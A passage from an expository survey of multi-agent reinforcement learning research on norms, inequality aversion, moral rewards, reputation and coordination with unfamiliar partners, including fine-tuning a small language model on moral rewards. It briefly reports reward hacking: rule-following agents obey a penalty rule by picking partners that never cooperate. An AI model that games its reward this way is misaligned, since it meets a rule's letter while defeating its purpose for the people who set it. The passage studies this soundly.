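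All the agents became foragers without sanctions, but with evolved norms they divided the work and earned nearly as much reward as when a computer assigned every role. Under one typical norm, hunters took 2.28 from foragers and gave 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers. In a second game, selfish herders quickly used up the grass in a shared pasture, while norms often preserved it. In both games, groups with evolved norms also did better than agents trained to value their neighbours' rewards.

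Yaman and colleagues repeated the search 30 times in each of five versions of each game. With no penalty for extra rules, the searches usually produced complicated norms that differed from one another. With a penalty, they tended to produce the same norms. In the simplest version of the settlement game, where waste and attacks never occur, every search ended with one of two single-rule norms. Either hunters took resources from foragers, or foragers gave resources to hunters. The first is a punishment and the second a reward, but both make hunting more attractive.

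This somewhat supports Hume's expectation that useful rules will recur while their details vary. However, the agreement depended on the penalty, which the designers also chose. They justify it by arguing that children and newcomers learn simple norms more easily, and Hutchins also expected moral codes to be short. Convergence was also less reliable in harder cases. With the penalty, only 4 of the 30 searches found norms that preserved the grass in one version of the pasture game, and only 7 of 30 did in another.

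### When the same process upholds good and bad rules

The four experiments with learning agents differ in where the norm comes from and why agents enforce it.

| Study | Source of the norm | Reason to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Designers choose the taboo berries | A net payment of 15 |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Agents' own early punishments | An added reward for agreeing with the group |
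| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Designers define just punishment | A net payment of 2 |
| Yaman and colleagues | A search for high average reward | Agents have no choice |

Vinitsky and colleagues provide the best evidence that learners can develop a norm whose content nobody specified. But their agents learn what the group punishes, and the added reward is the same whether the group punishes free riding or red planting. The researchers acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or "deeply unfair" norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but also as a reason for caution about using the method elsewhere.

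Yaman and colleagues also say of their own model that, with the right norm, sanctions can push learning "in any direction". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar conclusion in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The fact that a population enforces a rule is therefore very weak evidence that the rule is good. In the berry experiment, the two taboos looked the same to any agent that had not worked out what the poison did.

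An experimenter can still apply Hume's test of usefulness by seeing how a group does without the rule. In the berry experiment, some populations were trained without the pointless taboo, and the result depended on the stage of training. Midway through, these populations did worse, so a rule against eating a harmless berry appeared useful. The advantage was no longer significant later, when agents with only one taboo had also learned to enforce it. Removing a rule shows its effect on a particular group at a particular stage, and that effect may have little to do with what the rule forbids.

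A defender of morality as cooperation could reply that groups with bad norms will eventually lose out to groups with better ones. The search in Yaman and colleagues' model works this way and does find useful norms. But it selects for average reward, so it would favour a norm that ruined a few agents if the rest gained enough to raise the average. Köster and colleagues doubt that selection between groups would act on individual rules at all. In their model, it would favour the general practice of punishing whatever the group forbids, since that practice can uphold important rules once they exist, and pointless rules could survive along with it.

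The other way to remove a bad norm is for the group's members to reconsider it. Agents with frozen classifiers cannot revise their view of what the group punishes, even in a blue field that none of them prefers. Letting the classifiers keep learning did not improve the agents' judgment. In the cleaning game, a useful norm broke down and total reward fell, because the agents could change their view of what the group punished but could not judge whether the norm was worth keeping.

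## Experiments with fairness or moral rules written into the reward

The added reward for punishing with the group does not depend on how a norm affects anyone. Other researchers have added rewards that do, such as a penalty for inequality or a share in a partner's payoff. Their agents usually cooperate more, although some are easy to exploit and others divide the gains very unequally. These results are evidence of moral learning only to the extent that the agents learned something the reward did not already specify.

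### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues based their added reward on a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who explained people's choices in laboratory games by supposing that many people dislike inequality. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ with reward $r_i$ learns from

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i,$$

where

$$\text{behind}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad \text{ahead}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j).$$

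The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second measures how far the agent is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two aversions envy and guilt. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ for envy and $\beta = 0.05$ for guilt.

Suppose three agents have eaten 6, 3 and 0 apples. With these weights, the formula gives:

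| Agent | Apples | Loss from envy | Loss from guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.05/2 × (3 + 6) = 0.225 |
| B | 3 | 5/2 × 3 = 7.5 | 0.05/2 × 3 = 0.075 |
| C | 0 | 5/2 × (6 + 3) = 22.5 | 0 |

If C is envious, it now has a motive to punish. Fining A takes 1 from C and 50 from A, which leaves A at −44 and C at −1. Only B is still ahead of C, by 4, so C's loss from envy falls to 10. C is now 43 ahead of A, which adds a guilt loss of about 1.1. C's total still rises from −22.5 to about −12.1, although it has gained no apples and the fine took 1 from it.

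In Harvest and Cleanup, agents eat at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of reward that fade at each step, and let every agent see everyone's total. The gradual fading helps explain how such a small weight on guilt can matter. An agent that goes one apple ahead of all the others loses 0.05 immediately and slightly less on each later step. If the total kept 95% of its value at each step, these losses would add up to 1, cancelling the reward for the apple.

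Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high total reward. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, envy improved results much more than guilt did, even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined those that ate too much.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning reduces its lead, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. A fine may drive an agent out of the apple field, but it does not make cleaning more attractive. Harvest requires restraint, which guilt does not reliably teach because it changes with the positions of the remaining apples. A fine, however, comes just when an agent overeats. When the researchers delayed the added reward, its benefits disappeared. Guilt and envy therefore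 seem to help by giving agents early feedback, so that they need not learn how an act now leads to a shortage hundreds of steps later.

Both motives have drawbacks. Envious groups in Harvest lost a lot of reward to fines. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group must be guilty for cooperation to last. Hughes and colleagues also tested both forms of inequality aversion by putting pairs of agents in separate rooms with a button. Guilty agents pressed it to give away their own apples, much as people give money to strangers in experiments. Envious agents pressed it to remove a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing from it.

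### Agents that want others to earn more

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred division of resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a range that includes competitive people, who want to outdo others by as much as possible, and altruists, who want others to have as much as possible. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the preference as an angle:

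$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert,$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the agent's target and $w$ sets how much the target matters. An agent that earns the same as the others' average is at 45°. A target of 75° means that the agent wants the others to earn almost four times as much as it does. McKee and colleagues treat 0° as selfish, but the formula gives even these agents a slight dislike of others' earnings, which move $\theta$ away from 0.

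They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality is again 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
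| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward, but a few agents collected most of it, which the total alone doesn't show. Even if every agent prefers to leave the apples to others, some agents have to eat them. Most of the altruists did the work, while a few specialised in "shouldering the 'burden' of being selfish", as McKee and colleagues put it.

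Mixed populations had higher median rewards than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of motives, but they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the success of the mixed populations averaging 75° could come from the average instead of the mixture. At an average of 45°, where they tested both kinds, mixing made little difference in Cleanup. Among mixed populations in Harvest, those with a wider spread of targets did slightly better when the average was high, but the researchers found no significant effect of spread in Cleanup.

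McKee and colleagues then examined one successful mixed population in each game. In Harvest, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone. They also kept further away from other agents, which allowed them to harvest separate patches without exhausting any. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and often started before the apples ran out. The added reward had no term for distance or the timing of cleaning, so the agents learned these habits on their own.

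### Utilitarian, rule-following and virtuous agents

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained each moral agent only on a reward drawn from moral philosophy. A selfish agent learned from its own payoff.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
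| Virtue of equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Virtue of kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed virtue | An equal mixture of equality and kindness |

The rule-following agent stands for deontological ethics, which judges acts by whether they conform to duties. The agents played three repeated games in pairs, including a version of chicken called the volunteer's dilemma:

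| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

For a utilitarian agent, these games are no longer dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the total whatever the partner does, and it also raises the total in the other two games. The kind agent has even less to learn, because it is rewarded just for cooperating.

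Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. In the prisoner's dilemma, utilitarian, rule-following, kind and mixed-virtue agents always cooperated with one another. They also cooperated with selfish agents, which exploited them in every run. The rule-following agent was allowed to retaliate against a defector, but its reward was 0 either way, so it had no incentive to protect itself.

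Selfish agents cooperated more in the other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, two selfish agents cooperated with each other in 21% of runs, and a selfish agent and most kinds of moral agent did so in over 40%. Selfish agents still exploited the moral agents in up to 57% of runs. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator brings no gain, selfish agents cooperated with most moral agents in over 55% of runs.

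The equality agent was less cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they defect and 3 if they cooperate. Both outcomes are equal, so either one earns the agent the full reward of 1. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although they slowly learned to cooperate with much longer training. Within the normal training time, rewarding equality produced less equality than rewarding kindness or total welfare did.

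### When moral agents choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents chose whom to play with after seeing everyone's last move. The nine types of agent were the selfish type, four types from the earlier study and four with the opposite rewards. An aggressive agent, for example, was rewarded for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

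About 70% of agents cooperated by the end of training when most of the population was utilitarian or kind, compared with about 60% when most of it followed the rule. The rule-following agents cooperated almost all the time, but they learned to choose aggressive partners because they were penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, which made a partner that never cooperated the safest choice. These partners exploited them, and rule-following agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type across the populations.

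Selfish agents mostly defected, but they cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were in the majority. Tennant and colleagues think the selfish agents were responding to the equality agents, which cooperated at about the same rate, but they did not isolate the cause. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which purely selfish agents learned to cooperate without any moral reward because others preferred cooperative partners, whereas partner choice worked against cooperation among rule-following agents.

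### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small pretrained language model from Google. They described the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the model without naming the game, and called the two choices "action1" and "action2". The model trained for 1,000 episodes against either tit-for-tat or a copy of itself that was also learning.

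The model learned to defect against tit-for-tat when its reward was its own payoffs, and learned mutual cooperation under the utilitarian reward. It almost never defected against a cooperator when breaking the rule carried a penalty of 3, and it came to prefer cooperation even where the rule did not require it. Models that had learned to be selfish became more cooperative when the researchers switched to a moral reward halfway through training.

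Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games with new labels for the choices. The rule-following model almost always avoided defecting against a cooperator in these games too. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, including in a game where both players would earn more by defecting. It had learned to cooperate, which maximised total payoff in the training game, but it had not learned to work out which action would maximise total payoff in other games.

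Another test suggests that what the models learned was partly tied to the words used as action labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the model could not adjust. The main test used new labels, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, so a habit of choosing the lower number would also explain the utilitarian model's answers, though not those of the rule-following model, which often defected after its opponent had defected. This evidence comes from one very small model, and larger ones may generalise differently.

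### Reputation instead of an added motive

Designers can also leave agents' rewards alone and give them information about one another's past behaviour. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an account of a doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam, studied 500 Q-learners that met at random to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could see its own reputation and its partner's, which were either good or bad. After each round, a central rule updated the reputations:

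| Rule | Cooperate with good | Defect against good | Cooperate with bad | Defect against bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Under the two successful rules, agents learned to cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that everyone else already behaves this way. An agent that defects against a partner in good standing gains 1 but loses 3 in the next round, when its new partner defects against it. It can regain good standing in that round by cooperating. Defecting therefore leaves it worse off if $3\gamma > 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor,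 so even a fairly impatient agent has a reason to cooperate.

The table also suggests why the other rules fail. Under image score, an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. Under shunning, anyone who meets an agent with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

Even under a good rule, a reputation has little value until enough agents take it into account. Chiva Gil found a tipping point beyond which the population moved rapidly to cooperation. Stern judging needed fewer discriminating agents to reach it than simple standing did. Success also depended on details of the learning algorithm. This may help explain why earlier results were less encouraging. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which cooperation arose only when the researchers included agents with fixed strategies or added a bonus to the reward.

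Fairness between groups is harder to achieve. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) models a population with a majority and a minority identity. The majority can cooperate without the minority, but if the majority defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members. Learning agents could reach fair cooperation, but they cooperated less on average. When the benefits of cooperation were low, they also needed some cooperators at the start.

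Reputation can also affect how agents learn. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with good reputations give more weight to information from their neighbours, while those with bad reputations rely mainly on their own experience. This increased cooperation without directly rewarding it.

Chiva Gil's agents are self-interested learners, so their cooperation cannot come from a concern for others built into the reward. But the designers wrote the standard of good conduct into the reputation rule, as Geng and colleagues did in their reputation model. The choice of standard has moral consequences, because stern judging gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps an agent in bad standing, while simple standing allows such help. The learners adapt to whichever rule they face and cannot propose a better one.

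### Pedestrians and vehicles

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took their social rewards from human behaviour. They recorded 3,456 simulated encounters at a crossing between a pedestrian and a vehicle, each controlled by a different person. Players started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

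Yang and colleagues compared good encounters with bad ones and identified three principles. The outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and both should recognise who has the advantage. They put these principles in a language model's instructions and trained a faster program to copy the model's decisions. Pairs made up of this program and a person scored 43% more in total than pairs of people.

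They also trained two reinforcement learners. One learned from a reward based on its own score in the task. At each step, the other received

$$r^{\text{social}} = r^{\text{task}} + 0.010\,\frac{\Delta W}{100} - 0.010\,\max(0, E - 5.27) - 0.020\,\frac{\lvert S - 90\rvert}{90},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the two players' combined expected score and $E$ measures how uncertain the outcome has been so far. $S$ is the sum of the players' social value orientations in degrees, estimated from their movements. It is close to 90 when one yields and the other goes ahead.

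The estimated chance of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the task-only agent and 0.05 for the agent with social terms. In a tournament of ten programs, the social agent came first in both its own score and the combined score. The task-only agent's own score was fairly high, but its combined score was notably lower because it often did well at its opponents' expense.

Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising the task alone does not produce social coordination, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that a self-interested reward can leave room for improvement that would benefit both sides. The two rewards also gave different weights to the parts they shared. The social agent's penalty for a likely collision was 0.030, twice the other agent's 0.015, so some of its safety may come from ordinary caution. Both agents began with a policy that imitated human players and trained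 against opponents that did not learn, so neither had to develop a norm from nothing. The researchers had also already extracted the social principles from people, so the social agent did not discover unaided how to achieve the improvement.

### Was the morality found or supplied?

A sceptic can object that these agents acquired only the morality that their designers gave them. The objection is hard to answer for the kind agent, which is rewarded directly for cooperating. It also applies to the utilitarian agent, for which cooperation is the best choice whatever its partner does. The clearest example is the 2024 experiment by Tennant and colleagues, in which the same algorithm taught kind agents to cooperate and aggressive agents to defect. The agents learned to act on whichever motive the designers chose, and training did not correct the bad ones.

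Hughes and colleagues reply that many people dislike inequality. When experimenters give someone money and the chance to share it with an anonymous stranger, most people offer between 10% and 50%. If human moral learning begins with social motives, a purely self-interested agent is a poor model of it, so they describe their added reward as a bias that individuals bring to learning. They rejected the simpler option of rewarding every agent for the group's total, partly because it would assume the altruism they wanted to explain.

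This reply justifies supplying a motive, but not supplying the rule that the agents are meant to discover. Without being told to, the envious agents in Harvest fined those that overate, the guilty agents in Cleanup left most of the cleaning to two of their number, and altruistic agents spread out among the patches. Such behaviour is better evidence of bottom-up learning than the kind agent's cooperation, and it fits Hume's picture of invented rules backed by natural sympathy. However, the agents learned ways to satisfy preferences they already had, so an agent that learned to reduce inequality did not thereby learn that inequality is bad.

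Another weakness of the comparison with people is that human social motives come from evolution and upbringing, while Hughes and colleagues chose the strengths of guilt and envy by testing which worked best in their games. Their results show that such motives can support cooperation, but not that learners in such a world would tend to acquire them. They left open whether a population could evolve a dislike of inequality on its own.

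### The case for hybrid methods

Engineers often aim to supply some of the morality themselves. Tennant and colleagues argue for hybrid methods, which combine stated principles with learning. They point out that moral behaviour is hard to learn from examples alone, because people disagree about the right answers. Learners may also find ways to collect a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, a problem known as reward hacking.

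Regulators can read fixed rules, but such rules can leave a machine unable to act. Tennant and colleagues cite an example from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot endangers the people it works for by standing still, because moving either way would make it more likely to break one of its laws. They add that researchers have observed similar deadlocks in real robots. An agent that learns from a moral reward can weigh such conflicts, and people can still inspect the principle behind the reward.

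The experiments give this argument some support. When the rule-following agents began choosing aggressive partners, Tennant and colleagues could trace the behaviour to a single penalty in the reward. Finding the cause would be much harder in a model that had learned its values from thousands of human ratings. But the behaviour also shows that an explicit principle does not prevent reward hacking, since the agents obeyed the rule by avoiding the situation it covered.

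Hybrid methods also require someone to choose the principles. Tennant and colleagues leave this choice open, writing that "those values themselves are interchangeable" and that a system's user can supply them. This flexibility helps engineers, who may need to serve people with different values, but it also means that a hybrid method's success is not evidence for the particular morality its designers put in.

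## Tests of what trained agents have learned

Total reward, equality and rates of cooperation describe whole populations, and very different agents can produce the same figures. An agent that leaves apples for others may dislike inequality, may be avoiding a fine, or may be repeating a habit that was once rewarded. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change conditions such as how much reward the agent loses by helping, who its partners are, or what the local rules are. Köster and colleagues did this on a small scale when they put copies of their agents alone in a room with one berry.

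### Fairness in a small world

In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas, later a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed studying moral cognition in "moral gridworlds", small simulated worlds where agents learn to respond to moral considerations. Haas's example is an agent that learns to balance profit against fair dealing in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People often reject very unequal offers even though they lose money, so researchers can compare the agent's behavior with that of humans.

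The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* sets out the theory behind the proposal. Haas argues that besides reasoning and feeling, minds assign value, both to concrete things such as food and to abstract ones such as equality and justice. Reinforcement learners also assign value, so they may be able to model human morality if it depends on this process. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas aims to design systems that could pass a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's.

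*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) later reported an experiment similar to Haas's example. Reinforcement learners played the ultimatum game against a computer model of human players and learned to adapt their behaviour to it. Using the model was cheaper and faster than using people.

A trained agent can make fair offers for selfish reasons. Suppose it has 10 coins to divide, and the simulated responder always accepts 5 coins but accepts 2 coins only 30% of the time. Offering 5 earns the agent 5, while offering 2 earns it 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 on average. A purely selfish agent therefore learns to split the coins equally, and a judge who saw only its offers might take it for a fair person. If the responder could no longer reject offers and the agent went on learning, it would learn to offer less, whereas a fair person would still split the coins equally.

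### Helping when it costs more

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried to measure motives by changing how much an agent must give up to do a good act. They imagine someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One could test for this motive by sending the date to work elsewhere or making the shifts longer. Even a sincere volunteer will quit if the shifts get long enough, but should last longer than one who wants to impress a date.

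Researchers measure animals' motivation in a similar way. An animal may have to press a lever 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for each successive reward, and the point at which it stops working is called its break point. Mao and colleagues propose two criteria for judging that one agent behaves more morally than another:

1. It is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant.
2. It still responds sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

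The second criterion is meant to rule out agents that ignore costs in general.

Mao and colleagues simulated a world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it, but it cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. They counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. They modelled the situation on studies of whether toddlers will leave a fun toy to fetch something for an adult.

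To make helping a greater sacrifice for the tall agent, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent could live on red fruit alone and could not eat while crossing the desert. The desert was up to 15 cells wide during training and up to 20 in the tests, where most of the widths were new to the agents. The agents' networks no longer changed during the tests, but their memory let the agents adjust to the conditions they met.

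The tall agent's reward included the aversion to being ahead that Hughes and colleagues called guilt:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

As in Hughes and colleagues' version, $\tilde r$ is a fading total of an agent's reward, and here it keeps 97.5% of its value at each step. Summed over time, one fruit eaten by the short agent therefore contributes 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. If the tall agent stays ahead throughout, and we ignore discounting, one act of helping reduces its total penalty by $40\beta$.

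| Tall agent | $\beta$ | Penalty saved by one act of helping | Result as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 30 | Consistently helped more than B |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | Helped less than A |
| C | 0.25 | 10 | Did not help at all once costs rose |

The result meets the first criterion, but Mao and colleagues did not test a morally neutral behaviour. Without that test, they write, they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition, because agent A may simply be inflexible. Removing the short agent would be a simple control, but it would probably not settle the matter, since they doubt that agents trained in this way would understand that the situation had changed.

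A better control could separate a moral motive from a habit, but not from a large reward. Suppose designers gave an agent 30 points for each yellow fruit it carried to a painted square. The agent would cross wide deserts to reach the square, and might still abandon less rewarding tasks when they became harder. If a hungry partner replaced the square, the agent would meet both criteria. The test measures how strong and selective a motive is, and the experimenters decide whether the behaviour it supports is moral.

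Someone who follows Hume might accept a strong, selective concern for others as a moral motive, but the width of the desert may be an uneven measure of how much each agent sacrifices. The tall agent's added reward depends on the gap between the two agents, which it can also narrow by eating less. By the formula, eating a fruit when it is already well ahead can lower its total reward. Missing meals in the desert may therefore be a smaller sacrifice for agent A than for agent C.

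### Among unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn to rely on one another's particular habits. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of tests that place trained agents among partners they have never met. Researchers can train their agents in each game's world for as long as they like, but the test partners come from a background population that they may not use in training. There are three kinds of test:

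1. **Resident:** the agents being tested outnumber the unfamiliar ones.
2. **Visitor:** the unfamiliar agents are the majority, and often have conventions of their own.
3. **Universalisation:** every player is a copy of the same agent.

The universalisation test examines what would happen if everyone behaved like the agent being tested, much like the Kantian step in Hutchins's derivation of a moral code. An agent can fail without behaving badly. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well with familiar and unfamiliar partners but poorly with copies of themselves. Each agent had specialised in a particular job, so a group of copies left other jobs undone.

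Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with a selfish version and a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards during training. On average, the prosocial agents did worse. In the stag hunt, for example, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. They had encountered only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. But in Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random behaviour. Prosocial agents also tended to leave their unfamiliar partners better off.

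The 2022 version of the test set, *Melting Pot 2.0*, has over 50 game worlds and 250 test scenarios, and standard algorithms still had much room for improvement in most of them. Its scores are easy to misread because they run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In a game called Coins, a random agent did so badly that all the trained agents appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent by staying out of its skilled partners' way.

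The main score is the average reward of the agents being tested and leaves out their partners' reward. A high score is therefore evidence of social skill but not of fairness, because an agent can score well by exploiting its partners. Researchers can measure the effect on the partners separately. The score also favours conformity. In one visitor test, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green ones, and the newcomers "must acquiesce" to green.

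### Which side of the road

Even agents with no conflict of interest can do badly with agents they did not train with. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built a traffic game in which ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals. An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Each convention worked well within its own group, but an agent moved to a group with the opposite convention earned much less.

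More training with the same partners would not have helped, because the agent needs information about the community it will join. Lerer and Peysakhovich recorded a small set $\mathcal{D}_i$ of situations and actions from that community for each agent $i$, and trained the agents together to increase

$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

The first term is the agent's expected return. The second rises as its policy $\pi_i$ becomes more likely to choose the recorded actions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to guide agents to the right side of the road. Agents that only imitated the recordings did badly because twenty examples are too few to teach driving, though they are enough for an agent to choose between two ways of driving that it can learn by practice.

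The method also worked in a communication game where a speaker has 20 symbols for three landmarks. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so two pairs that train separately are unlikely to share a code.

In the stag hunt, no pair trained in the ordinary way learned to hunt together, but agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often did, and so reached a better outcome. The researchers had trained the hunters with different payoffs, under which plants were worthless. Newcomers can therefore learn a useful practice by observing a community, even when they would be unlikely to rediscover it by trial and error.

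### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how separately trained agents could cooperate at their first meeting, with no community to observe. They proposed training agents not to depend on arbitrary choices.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They earn 1 each if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose different sides. They can also both slow down and edge past each other, which earns 0.8. In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. In other-play, the copy's view of the road is mirrored half the time, in which case choosing left makes it keep right.

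| Policy | Reward with an exact copy | Average reward with a randomly mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slow down | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Self-play leads to one of the first two policies, and the agent then collides with half the strangers it meets. Other-play leads to the third. In general, self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, while other-play maximises

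$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling the game that leave it essentially the same. On the road, there are two: leaving everything as it is and swapping left with right.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11, so other-play chooses the tenth.

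They also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

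The self-play agents had developed private codes. One used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

Other-play requires designers to identify the symmetries in advance, and it works best when the partner has trained in the same way. An agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions can still coordinate poorly with a group that already follows one.

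The method can also remove some of the arbitrary content from a learned norm. If a rule survives when the designers scramble every label that makes no difference to the game, its content is more likely to come from the structure of the game than from accidents of training. Surviving is not enough to make a rule good, let alone moral in Turiel's sense. The rule of choosing the tenth lever survives because that lever is easy to single out, even though it gives a smaller reward than the others. A natural law theorist might still hope that moral principles would be among the rules that survive.

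### Learning a community's silly rules

NormGym tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar norm from the behaviour around it. In this November 2026 test, Li and colleagues placed newcomers among agents that enforce silly rules. The rules are arbitrary so that language models cannot rely on norms they already know.

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
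| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may be in a marked area |

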